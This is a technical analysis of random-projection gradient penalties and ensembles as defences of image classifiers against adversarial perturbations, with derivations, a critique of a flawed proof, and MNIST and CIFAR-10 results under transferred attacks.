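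Carbone and colleagues also cite earlier defences that randomly resize images or add noise between layers. These rely on the idea that networks usually tolerate random perturbations, while randomness might weaken deliberate ones. Unlike those defences, which stay random when the network is in use, the RP-Regularizer uses randomness only during training. The trained network therefore has no added randomness, and standard white-box attacks apply to it directly.

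### The random matrix

Each projection uses a $k \times d$ matrix $R$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $k < d$. The entries are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. (The paper gives the distribution as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/\sqrt{k})$ in one place and $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/k)$ in another, which agree if the first uses the standard deviation and the second the variance.) Multiplying an image by $R$ gives $k$ numbers, each a random weighted sum of all the pixel values. Neighbouring numbers in the result don't correspond to neighbouring pixels, so it is not a smaller picture.

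The variance of $1/k$ comes from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about reducing the number of dimensions. Take $n$ points, a tolerance $\eta$ between 0 and 1/2, and $k > 8\log n/\eta^2$. For any two of the points, $u$ and $v$, the lemma as Carbone and colleagues give it is

$$P\Big[(1-\eta)\|u-v\|_2^2 \,\le\, \|Ru-Rv\|_2^2 \,\le\, (1+\eta)\|u-v\|_2^2\Big] \;\ge\; 1-2e^{-(\eta^2-\eta^3)k/4}$$

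The projection thus roughly preserves the distance between any two images. With 50 images, $k = 400$ and a tolerance of 0.3, the squared distance between a given pair changes by at most 30% with probability at least 99.6%. Larger collections need more dimensions. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, even a tolerance close to 1/2 requires a $k$ of about 352, nearly half the original 784.

This lemma matters most for the RP-Ensemble, whose added classifiers work on the projected images. The network in the RP-Regularizer never receives a $k$-dimensional projection, but the same scaling applies. When the entries of $R$ have variance $1/k$, the average of $\|Ru\|_2^2$ over random matrices is exactly $\|u\|_2^2$.

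### How each penalty works

Write $g(x)$ for the loss gradient at an image $x$ with its true label. For $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, the projected image $Rx$ is too short for the network to accept, so a second matrix has to map it back to $d$ values. Carbone and colleagues use the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse $R^\dagger$, which equals $R^\top(RR^\top)^{-1}$ when the rows of $R$ are independent. The mapped-back image is

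$$x^\dagger = R^\dagger R\,x$$

It is the closest point to $x$ among all weighted sums of the rows of $R$. Whatever part of the image lay in the other $d-k$ directions is lost. The two penalties are

$$\mathcal{R}_{v1} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\|g(x^\dagger)\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{v2} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\|R\,g(x)\|_2^2$$

A three-pixel image shows how $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ and $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ differ. Let $x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.5)$ and let $R$ have the single row $(1, 1, 0)$. Then $Rx = 1.0$, and mapping this back gives $x^\dagger = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, in which the first two pixels are replaced by their average and the third is black. $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ uses the squared norm of the loss gradient at this altered image. For $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, suppose the loss gradient at the original image is $(0.1, -0.3, 0.2)$, which has a squared norm of 0.14. Multiplying it by $R$ gives $-0.2$,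 so this draw contributes $(-0.2)^2 = 0.04$ to the penalty.

Doubling the row to $(2, 2, 0)$ would leave $x^\dagger$ unchanged, because the pseudo-inverse cancels the scale, but it would quadruple the contribution to $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$. The variance of $1/k$ therefore affects $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ but not $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$.

Training with either penalty repeats the following steps for each minibatch, a small random set of training images:

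1. Compute the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered images.
2. Draw the number of projections $p$ at random, and a size $k_j$ for each projection.
3. Fill each matrix $R_j$ with fresh Gaussian numbers of variance $1/k_j$.
4. For $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, compute $x^\dagger$ for every image and matrix, run the network on it, and take the squared norm of the loss gradient there, using the original label. For $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, compute the loss gradient at every original image, multiply it by each $R_j$, and take the squared norm of the product.
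5. Average these squared norms over images and projections, multiply by λ, and add the result to the loss from step 1.
6. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

Carbone and colleagues present the method as a variant of total variation, a technique from image denoising that Chris Finlay and co-authors had already used as a penalty on the loss gradient. Total variation averages the gradient's norm without squaring it, but both versions of the RP-Regularizer square it.

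For MNIST, they drew between 2 and 8 projections per step, with sizes between 15 and 25. For CIFAR-10, they used a single projection with a size between 5 and 10. They give no unit for these sizes, but a figure caption describes 25×25 projections of 28×28 digits, so the sizes are probably side lengths and $k$ is their square. The table assumes this, and also that each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has its own projection.

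| | MNIST | CIFAR-10, one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, $d$ | 784 | 1,024 |
| Projections per step, $p$ | 2 to 8 | 1 |
| Projected values, $k$ | 225 to 625 | 25 to 100 |
| Share of the squared norm that $x^\dagger$ keeps on average, $k/d$ | 29% to 80% | 2% to 10% |
| Relative standard deviation of $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ for one image, $\sqrt{2/(pk)}$ | 2% to 7% | 14% to 28% |

If the sizes were instead the values of $k$ themselves, $x^\dagger$ would keep only 2% to 3% of the squared norm on MNIST and at most 1% on CIFAR-10.

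### $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ as a noisy estimate of the ordinary penalty

Carbone and colleagues do not compare the average of $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ with the plain gradient penalty, but the calculation is short. Each entry of $Rg$ is a sum of the entries of $g$ with independent random weights of variance $1/k$. It therefore has mean 0 and variance $\|g\|_2^2/k$. Adding up the squares of $k$ such entries gives

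$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\|Rg\|_2^2 = k\cdot\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{k} = \|g\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is the double backpropagation penalty. The equality holds for every $k$, so it still holds when $k$ is drawn at random. It also holds for the derivatives with respect to the network's weights, because $R$ does not depend on the weights. With the same λ, training on $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ follows, on average, the objective that Ross and Doshi-Velez used.

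The estimate from one matrix is $\|g\|_2^2$ times the average of $k$ squared standard Gaussian variables, so its relative standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/k}$. Averaging over $p$ matrices of the same size reduces this to $\sqrt{2/(pk)}$. In the three-pixel example, with $k = p = 1$, the standard deviation is 141% of the mean, so a single draw could give 0.04 when the average is 0.14. At the settings for MNIST, the figure is a few per cent. Errors on different images also partly cancel within a minibatch. If all the images share one matrix, the correlation between the errors on two of them is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is small unless the gradients point in similar directions.

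The weight updates are noisier than the penalty's value. In the weight gradient of $\|Rg\|_2^2$, the vector $R^\top R g$ replaces the $g$ of the ordinary penalty. The two are equal on average, but their difference has a typical length of $\sqrt{(d+1)/(pk)}$ times the length of $g$. This factor is 0.63 for MNIST with five projections of $k = 400$, and 4.6 for a CIFAR-10 channel with one projection of $k = 49$. How much of this noise reaches the weights depends on the network. Noise sometimes helps training, but this noise is not concentrated in the directions in which the network is vulnerable.

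Projecting the gradient does not save computing time. Backpropagation computes all $d$ entries of the loss gradient in a single backward pass, and $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ requires all of them before the multiplication by $R$. At that point the training program can already calculate the exact value that the projections estimate, and each projection adds a multiplication by a $k \times d$ matrix. The program could obtain the $k$ projected slopes without the full gradient, but each one takes roughly a pass through the network, which is far more computation when $k$ is in the hundreds.

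With random projections, the penalty still suits ℓ2 attacks, because $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ estimates a squared ℓ2 norm, which to first order measures vulnerability to such attacks. Results for double backpropagation should therefore carry over to $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, apart from any effect of the noise. Carbone and colleagues count it as a strength that their methods do not depend on the norm an attacker uses, but this is true only in the sense that training involves no attack.

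### $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ as a penalty at degraded images

$\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ cannot be reduced to the ordinary penalty in this way, because it evaluates the gradient at the projected image $x^\dagger$ instead of at $x$. The matrix $R^\dagger R$ projects an image orthogonally onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace. All directions are equally likely, so on average $x^\dagger$ keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the squared norm of $x$.

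The average of $x^\dagger$ over many matrices is $(k/d)\,x$. A single mapped-back image is therefore the original with its brightness multiplied by about $k/d$, plus random noise whose squared norm averages $\tfrac{k}{d}\big(1-\tfrac{k}{d}\big)\|x\|_2^2$. On MNIST with $k = 400$, the digit fades to about half its brightness, and the noise has about the same norm as the faded digit. On a CIFAR-10 channel with $k = 49$, the picture fades to 5% of its brightness, and the noise has about 4.5 times the norm of the faded picture. A person would see only static, and the network probably loses most of the class information too. The noise also makes some pixel values negative, which never happens in real images.

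These changes are large compared with the perturbations an attacker may use. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) normalises MNIST with a pixel mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081, so a digit has a typical ℓ2 length of 9.4. The mapped-back copy is then about 4.2 from the original in ℓ2 distance when $k = 625$, and 7.9 when $k = 225$. An ℓ∞ attack with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can move an image at most 8.4. $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ therefore flattens the loss at points about as far from the digits as the strongest permitted attacks, but these points lie in random directions and are systematically shifted towards black.

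This could be an advantage over a penalty at the original images. The points $x^\dagger$ lie off the data surface, where Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue most of the danger lies, and a plain penalty never measures the slope there. Saturation may also affect $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ less, because a pre-trained classifier is likely to be less confident about a faded and noisy copy than about the original. With two classes, the loss gradient weights each logit's slope by one minus the probability of the true class. If that probability falls from 0.999 to 0.5, the squared gradient norm becomes 250,000 times larger for the same logit slopes, so the penalty can act on those slopes.

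The disadvantage is that $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ does not measure the gradient at the real training images. A flexible network could learn to make the loss flat around the noise-like mapped-back images while it stays steep around the real ones. This seems a real danger on CIFAR-10, where the mapped-back images look so little like the originals. The algebra cannot show whether this happens, so it has to be tested experimentally.

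$\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ also requires a lot of computation. Each projection needs a pseudo-inverse, a forward pass through the network on the new images, and a backward pass to obtain the gradient before the optimiser can differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights. Carbone and colleagues used only one projection per step on CIFAR-10 to limit the computation, and they list a less computationally intensive RP-Regularizer as future work.

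### The claimed equivalence

An appendix to the paper states a theorem: if $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, then $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ and $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ become equivalent as $k$ tends to infinity, up to a constant factor that λ can absorb. The proof compares the two quantities for one image,

$$T_1 = \|g(x^\dagger)\|_2^2, \qquad T_2 = \|R\,g(x)\|_2^2$$

and has two parts. It first derives $\mathbb{E}[T_2] = \tfrac{d}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[T_1]$ for images that the projection leaves unchanged. It then argues that every image is nearly unchanged when $k$ is large. Both parts contain an error.

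The derivation assumes that the columns of $R$ are orthogonal and that every image lies in the subspace that $R$ preserves. Neither assumption can hold exactly when $k < d$, because $k$ dimensions cannot contain $d$ nonzero orthogonal columns, and $R$ must map some nonzero images to zero. The orthogonality assumption is harmless because the inner product of two different columns is zero on average.

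The factor $d/k$ is a more serious problem. In the expansion of $\mathbb{E}\|Rg\|_2^2$, each squared entry of $g$ is multiplied by the average squared length of a column of $R$. A column has $k$ entries of variance $1/k$, so this average is 1. The proof instead uses $d/k$, which is the average squared length of a row. That value contradicts the paper's own version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, since a random projection that multiplied squared lengths by $d/k$ would not roughly preserve distances. For images that the projection leaves unchanged, the correct result is $\mathbb{E}[T_2] = T_1$.

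For the second part, Carbone and colleagues claim that

$$P\Big(\|x^\dagger - x\|_2^2 > \epsilon\,\|x\|_2^2\Big) \le \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\pi}\Big)^k$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of the squared norm that the projection removes. The number of pixels $d$ does not appear in this bound, which is suspicious, because a projection to 400 dimensions removes far more from an image with a million pixels than from one with 500. A check with $d = 784$ and $k = 225$ confirms the problem. According to the bound, the probability that the projection removes more than half of the squared norm is about $10^{-17}$. In fact it removes 71% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it removes more than half almost every time.

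The proof mistakenly assumes that all angles between a random direction and the image are equally likely. This holds in a plane, but in a space of many dimensions nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to any given image. With 784 pixels, the typical cosine of the angle is about 0.036, so projecting onto one direction preserves about 1/784 of the squared norm, and projecting onto $k$ perpendicular directions preserves about $k/784$.

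For $x^\dagger$ to approach $x$, the ratio $k/d$ must therefore approach 1. But the theorem requires only that $k$ grow in proportion to $d$, so the ratio could settle at 1/4, and the mapped-back image would then lose three quarters of its squared norm however large the image becomes. If the ratio approaches 1, the factor $d/k$ also approaches 1 and no longer matters. Even then, the gradients at $x$ and $x^\dagger$ agree only if the gradient changes smoothly between them, and in a ReLU network the gradient can jump.

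Whether any equivalence still holds depends on which gradient $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ uses. The paper's formula differentiates the loss at $x^\dagger$ with respect to $x$. Taken literally, this applies the chain rule to the projection too and gives $R^\dagger R\,g(x^\dagger)$, the gradient through the projection. However, the text describes gradients "computed on the projected data", which suggests $g(x^\dagger)$, the gradient at the projected image, and the proof also uses this. The table shows how much the choice matters for simple loss functions, where $z$ is the image the network receives and each entry is an average over random matrices.

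| Loss as a function of $z$ | $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ | $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, gradient at the projected image | $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, gradient through the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $w\cdot z$ | $\|w\|_2^2$ | $\|w\|_2^2$ | $\tfrac{k}{d}\|w\|_2^2$ |
| Bowl with its lowest point at the black image: $\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$ | $\|x\|_2^2$ | $\tfrac{k}{d}\|x\|_2^2$ | $\tfrac{k}{d}\|x\|_2^2$ |
| Bowl with its lowest point at the training image: $\tfrac12\|z-x\|_2^2$ | 0 | $\big(1-\tfrac{k}{d}\big)\|x\|_2^2$ | 0 |

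When the gradient is taken at the projected image, the ratio between the two penalties is 1 for the linear loss and $d/k$ for the bowl around the black image. For the bowl around the training image, $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ is zero and $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ is not, so there is no ratio. No choice of λ can therefore make the two penalties agree on all three losses. A well-fitted training image is most like the third case, with almost no loss or gradient at the image but a rising loss around it.

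With the gradient through the projection, the paper's factor $d/k$ is correct in all three rows. But this agreement depends on the bowls being equally steep in every direction. A counterexample is the two-pixel image $x = (1, 0)$ with the bowl $\tfrac12\big(3(z_1-1)^2 + z_2^2\big)$, which is centred on $x$ and whose slope rises three times as fast along the first pixel as along the second. Here $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ is still zero, but $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ with $k = 1$ averages 0.25. Real loss functions curve very unevenly, so the equivalence fails for them too, except where the loss is almost linear all the way from $x$ to $x^\dagger$.

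$\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ and $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ are therefore separate penalties that each need their own λ and their own tests. The same λ can give very different regularisation strengths under the two penalties, and the conversion between their λ values changes with the network and during training.

### Projecting the outputs

Random projection saves computing time when it acts on the network's outputs rather than its inputs. Backpropagation computes the derivatives of a single number, such as the loss, with respect to all the pixels in one backward pass. The Jacobian contains the derivatives of all $K$ logits, so computing it exactly takes $K$ backward passes, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

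Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, avoid this by combining the logits before differentiating. They draw a random vector $r$ of $K$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, multiply each logit by its number and add up the results. Since differentiation is linear,

$$\nabla_x\,(r\cdot z) = J^\top r$$

where $z$ is now the vector of logits and $J$ the Jacobian. One backward pass gives the left-hand side without ever forming $J$. The average of $\|J^\top r\|_2^2$ over random vectors is $\|J\|_F^2$, the sum of the squares of all the entries of the Jacobian, because the average of $rr^\top$ is the identity matrix. Varga and colleagues call the resulting penalty SpectReg, and their aim was better accuracy on ordinary images, especially with few training examples, and not resistance to attacks.

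They also point out that double backpropagation penalises a projection of the Jacobian, but with weights that depend on the network's output and shrink as the network becomes confident. The weights in $r$ do not depend on the output, so SpectReg still penalises steep logits on an image that the network classifies with near certainty. Like the operator norm, though, SpectReg also counts changes in the logits that cannot alter the label.

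Hoffman and colleagues use a similar estimator with a random vector $v$ of length 1, which requires an extra factor of $K$:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J^\top v\|_2^2$$

The factor appears in this identity and in the paper's algorithm, but it is missing from the paper's formula for the average over a finite number of vectors. Implementing that formula as printed would weaken the penalty tenfold on MNIST and a thousandfold on ImageNet.

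Hoffman and colleagues derive the variance of the estimate from one random vector. Relative to the square of the mean, it is at most

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K+2}$$

for any network and dataset. With ten classes, the standard deviation for one image is therefore at most 122% of the mean, and with a thousand classes at most 141%. The worst case arises when the rows of the Jacobian are all multiples of one another. If they are perpendicular and of equal length, the estimate has no error at all. Averaging over a minibatch of 100 images reduces the limit for ten classes to about 12%, provided the errors are independent.

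In practice, one random vector per image gave a precise enough estimate. On MNIST, networks trained with one vector, with three, and with the exact Jacobian had nearly identical accuracy and Jacobian norms. Training with one vector took about 1.3 times as long as training without a penalty, and the largest slowdown observed was a factor of about 2, for a larger network on CIFAR-10. On MNIST test images, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm $\|J\|_F$ from 32.9 to 1.1, and accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the norm from 115.1 to 4.0, and accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%.

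Projecting the outputs gives a larger error per image than $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ does at the MNIST settings, but it needs one backward pass instead of $K$.

### Averaging gradients over networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, which reflects how well each set of weights fits the training data. It classifies an image by averaging the predictions of networks drawn from that distribution. Carbone and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Carbone, Matthew Wicker and others that such networks resist gradient-based attacks under certain theoretical assumptions. These include unlimited training data, infinitely wide networks and a prior distribution that favours no weights over others.

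In this limit every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so the loss has no slope along the data surface. The data do not constrain the slope perpendicular to the surface, and for individual networks the loss can be very steep in that direction. But steep slopes in opposite directions cancel when averaged over the posterior, so the average loss gradient is zero even though an attacker could fool each network separately.

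The RP-Regularizer squares the norm before averaging, so this cancellation cannot occur. If two networks have loss gradients $v$ and $-v$ at some image, their average gradient is zero, but the average of their squared norms is $\|v\|_2^2$. Reducing the penalty therefore requires making the gradient itself small. The Bayesian method leaves the individual gradients large and relies on their average at test time, so it must run many networks for each image.

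The Bayesian result also applies only to the average gradient at points on the data surface, and an attack that begins with a random step moves the input off that surface. A zero gradient can be a sign of either gradient masking or robustness, so a convincing test of a Bayesian network has to include attacks that use only its predictions.

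## Tests of the random-projection methods with transferred attacks

Carbone and colleagues tested the RP-Regularizer and the RP-Ensemble on adversarial versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. They generated these images by attacking an undefended network, then counted how many of them each defended network classified correctly. Every accuracy they report for a defended network under attack therefore comes from a transferred attack. Carbone's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Interpretability of Neural Networks’ Predictions under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), repeats the results and adds some details of the networks.

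### The experiment

The undefended networks, or baselines, were convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image. The MNIST baseline had four layers and classified 99.13% of the unaltered test digits correctly. The CIFAR-10 baseline had eight layers and reached 76.52%. The procedure was as follows:

1. Attack the baseline with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the ℓ∞ version of C&W, on both the training and the test images, with a maximum distance of 0.3.
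2. Train a comparison network on the altered training images from each attack.
3. Train the random-projection models without any altered images.
4. Measure the accuracy of every model on the 10,000 clean test images and on the altered copies from step 1.

Only the attacks on the baseline are white-box, although Carbone and colleagues describe the others that way too. For all the other models, the test represents an attacker who has the original network but knows nothing about the hardened one. This could happen if a company downloaded a public classifier, hardened it and kept the new weights secret. Even then, a better-informed attacker could train a similar hardened network and compute the attack on that. Mądry and colleagues found such attacks much more damaging than those computed on an ordinary network.

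Accuracy under a transferred attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Low accuracy therefore shows that a model is not robust, but high accuracy may only mean that the attack was designed for a different network.

The comparison networks from step 2 are a poor substitute for networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Carbone and colleagues computed the altered training images on the baseline and did not regenerate them as the new network learned. Each comparison network was therefore trained and tested on perturbations made in the same way on the same baseline. The PGD-trained network scored 99.02% on PGD images but only 44.60% on images from FGSM, a simpler attack with the same budget.

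The RP-Regularizer networks may have started from the baseline's weights or from random ones, since neither publication gives the starting weights. The thesis introduces both methods as ways to harden pre-trained classifiers. But Carbone and colleagues describe only the RP-Ensemble as building on a pre-trained model, and they call the pair "a fine-tuning method and a regularization method". It therefore seems more likely that the RP-Regularizer networks were trained from scratch. If so, only the RP-Ensemble results concern a pre-trained classifier.

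### The RP-Regularizer on MNIST

Carbone and colleagues trained six penalised MNIST networks, one for each version of the penalty at each of λ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table lists accuracies in per cent, with these six networks in order of clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 99.13 | 5.91 | 0.71 | 34.83 | 28.96 |
| Trained on FGSM images | 99.13 | 98.91 | 32.55 | 96.08 | 95.82 |
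| Trained on PGD images | 99.10 | 44.60 | 99.02 | 98.34 | 97.19 |
| Trained on DeepFool images | 99.03 | 23.11 | 35.55 | 99.20 | 95.70 |
| Trained on C&W images | 99.10 | 14.74 | 3.85 | 94.63 | 99.06 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, λ = 0.5 | 98.06 | 60.64 | 36.28 | 93.92 | 91.05 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, λ = 0.4 | 97.92 | 62.34 | 38.96 | 93.24 | 90.75 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, λ = 0.4 | 97.82 | 63.25 | 42.37 | 93.86 | 91.56 |
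| $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, λ = 0.6 | 97.80 | 62.78 | 42.61 | 94.05 | 91.73 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, λ = 0.6 | 97.69 | 65.25 | 45.77 | 93.45 | 90.70 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, λ = 0.5 | 97.53 | 69.12 | 52.39 | 94.44 | 91.96 |

The highest accuracy under PGD, 52.39%, came from $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ at λ = 0.5. This network made almost three times as many errors on clean digits as the baseline (2.47% against 0.87%). Since 52.39% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make the network misclassify at least 47.61% of the test digits, including those it misclassifies without an attack.

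PGD accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with λ. As λ increases, it rises from 38.96% to 52.39% and then falls to 42.61% for $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, and it falls from 42.37% to 36.28% and then rises to 45.77% for $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$. The sampling of test images cannot explain swings this large, because the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images is only half a percentage point. The swings must come from training, where the initial weights, the order of the images and the projections may all have varied. With one run per setting and no error bars, we cannot separate this variation from a real effect of λ. The average PGD accuracy is 44.7% for $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ and 41.5% for $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, but accuracy varies by about 13 and 9 points respectively across settings, so the results do not show that either version is better.

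Clean accuracy predicts PGD accuracy much better than λ does. Clean accuracy falls and PGD accuracy rises at every step down the table's six penalised rows. The middle two networks differ by only two clean digits, so their order is due to chance, but overall a half-point drop in clean accuracy corresponds to a 16-point rise in PGD accuracy. Perhaps the penalty had more effect in some runs than in others, making those networks flatter and less accurate. Or the less accurate networks may have resembled the baseline less, so its adversarial examples transferred to them less well. Attacks computed on the penalised networks themselves would distinguish the two explanations.

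### The missing control

Carbone and colleagues compare the defended models with the baseline, which is the network that the attacks were built to fool, so part of every improvement comes from being a different network. The obvious control is a second undefended network, trained on clean images from a different random start, but they do not report one.

The networks trained on DeepFool and C&W images are a rough substitute, because those images are comparatively close to the originals. Under FGSM, these two networks scored 23.11% and 14.74%, while all six penalised networks exceeded 60%. Under PGD, they scored 35.55% and 3.85%, while the penalised networks scored between 36.28% and 52.39%. The penalty therefore probably protects against transferred FGSM, and perhaps against transferred PGD.

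The penalised networks have no such advantage under DeepFool and C&W. Under DeepFool, the best of them scored 94.44%, against 94.63% for the network trained on C&W images. Under C&W, the best scored 91.96%, against 95.70% for the network trained on DeepFool images. Carbone and colleagues infer from the high scores under these two attacks that the RP-Regularizer works better against attacks that look for small perturbations. But every comparison network also scored above 94% under both attacks. A simpler explanation is that images placed just across the baseline's decision boundary transfer poorly to any other network.

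The C&W attack also seems to have been weak against the baseline itself. PGD fooled the baseline on all but 0.71% of the test digits, so nearly all of them have adversarial examples within 0.3. C&W, which measures distance in the same norm, left 28.96% correctly classified. It must have missed an adversarial example for at least 28% of the digits, possibly because it ran for too few steps.

### The RP-Regularizer on CIFAR-10

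For CIFAR-10, Carbone and colleagues trained one network with each version of the penalty, at λ = 0.5. They report results only for DeepFool and C&W.

| Network | Clean | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 76.52 | 39.77 | 0.00 |
| Trained on DeepFool images | 83.16 | 83.01 | 81.67 |
| Trained on C&W images | 83.44 | 83.23 | 82.79 |
| $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ | 56.51 | 55.20 | 54.29 |
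| $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ | 57.10 | 57.85 | 56.47 |

Accuracy under C&W rises from zero to more than 54%, but clean accuracy falls by about 20 points. The rise is also less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary second network would probably have done well too. The network trained on DeepFool images scored 81.67% on C&W images, though its training included none.

The $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ network was slightly more accurate on DeepFool images than on clean ones, so these perturbations evidently did it almost no harm. Many did not fool even the baseline, which classified 39.77% of the DeepFool images correctly but none of the C&W images. Nearly all the penalised networks' errors in this table are therefore ones they also make without an attack.

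The missing FGSM and PGD results matter because these attacks use the whole budget. Low accuracies would have been hard to interpret at the oversized budget of 0.3, but running FGSM and PGD at 8/255 would have allowed a comparison with other defences. The budget probably had little influence on the published DeepFool and C&W figures, since those attacks usually stop well short of it.

The networks trained on altered images are nearly seven points more accurate than the baseline on clean images. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so this gain suggests that the baseline was under-trained and that the extra training or the extra images helped. The thesis lists the layers and activation functions of these networks but not the number of training passes or the learning rate. The penalised networks score 26 or 27 points below the roughly 83% that the same kind of network could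 evidently reach.

### Possible causes of the CIFAR-10 result

Carbone and colleagues attribute the weaker result on CIFAR-10 to using one projection per step, which they chose to limit computing time. They state that the robustness of the RP-Regularizer improves with the number of projections. However, they never vary this number while holding the dataset and other settings fixed, and the two datasets differ in several other ways.

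| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Projections per step | 2 to 8 | 1 |
| Projection size | 15 to 25, for images 28 pixels wide | 5 to 10, for images 32 pixels wide |
| Values of λ | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Layers in the baseline | 4 | 8 |
| Clean accuracy of the baseline | 99.13% | 76.52% |
| Attacks with published results | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W | DeepFool, C&W |

Extra projections would only reduce the noise in the penalty. That noise was considerable on CIFAR-10 and could have slowed training, so the explanation is possible. But the penalised networks were at most 2.2 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Their accuracy was low even on clean images, and extra projections would have had to raise it to help much.

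The loss of clean accuracy is more plausibly due to something that affects both versions than to the degraded images in $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$. Small projections reduce those images to little more than noise, which could also have contributed. But this is unlikely to be the main cause, because $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ uses the real photographs and the two networks differ by only 0.6 points in clean accuracy.

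The value of λ may be too high for CIFAR-10. The loss gradient tends to be large on images that a network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and a CIFAR-10 network has many more of these than an MNIST network. The same λ can therefore make the penalty much larger relative to the cross-entropy. An excessive penalty would produce a network like the one in the table, which reacts little to small perturbations but is not very accurate. Too little training would also reduce clean accuracy. Lower values of λ and longer training would test these two explanations. For $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, replacing the single projection with the exact gradient norm would remove the projection noise without extra computation.

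### The RP-Ensemble

To build an RP-Ensemble, Carbone and colleagues draw $p$ random matrices $R_j$ and keep them fixed. Each matrix projects the entire training set to fewer dimensions, and a new classifier learns from the projected images. The new classifiers copy the architecture of the pre-trained network except for the first layer, which has to fit the smaller input. For a new image $x$, the ensemble chooses the class $y$ with the largest total probability:

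$$\arg\max_y \Big[\, p_g(y\,|\,x) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} p_j(y\,|\,R_j x) \Big]$$

where $p_g$ is the output of the pre-trained network and $p_j$ that of the classifier on projection $j$.

Suppose that an attack makes the pre-trained network give a wrong class a probability of 0.99, while each projected classifier gives 0.6 to the right class and 0.2 to that wrong one. With two projected classifiers, the wrong class has the higher summed probability, 1.39 to about 1.2, but with six, the right class has the higher sum, about 3.6 to 2.19. On a clean image, weak projected classifiers can similarly outvote a pre-trained network that was right.

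Carbone and colleagues trained 16 ensembles for MNIST, with 6 to 15 projections of size 8 to 20, and eight for CIFAR-10, with 3 to 12 projections of size 4 or 8. Selected results, again in per cent, show the trade-off.

| Dataset | Projections | Size | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 20 | 98.49 | 54.37 | 50.02 | 96.51 | 94.89 |
| MNIST | 15 | 20 | 98.40 | 57.91 | 55.57 | 96.80 | 95.29 |
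| MNIST | 15 | 8 | 97.47 | 64.82 | 60.30 | 94.62 | 93.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4 | 67.93 | – | – | 58.52 | 48.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8 | 67.66 | – | – | 61.00 | 53.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 8 | 62.99 | – | – | 60.81 | 58.75 |

On MNIST, adding projections at size 20 barely reduces clean accuracy and helps against all four attacks. Smaller projections help against FGSM and PGD but reduce accuracy on clean, DeepFool and C&W images. This fits the view that DeepFool and C&W images are nearly ordinary images for every network except the baseline, so accuracy on them follows clean accuracy.

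On CIFAR-10, increasing the ensemble from 3 to 12 projections of size 8 raises C&W accuracy by about five points and lowers clean accuracy by nearly five. Adding even three classifiers reduces clean accuracy by about nine points from the baseline's 76.52%. With 12 projections of size 8, the ensemble still beats both RP-Regularizer networks on clean, DeepFool and C&W images. On MNIST, the ensemble with 15 projections of size 8 has almost the same clean accuracy as the best RP-Regularizer network and does better under PGD but worse under FGSM.

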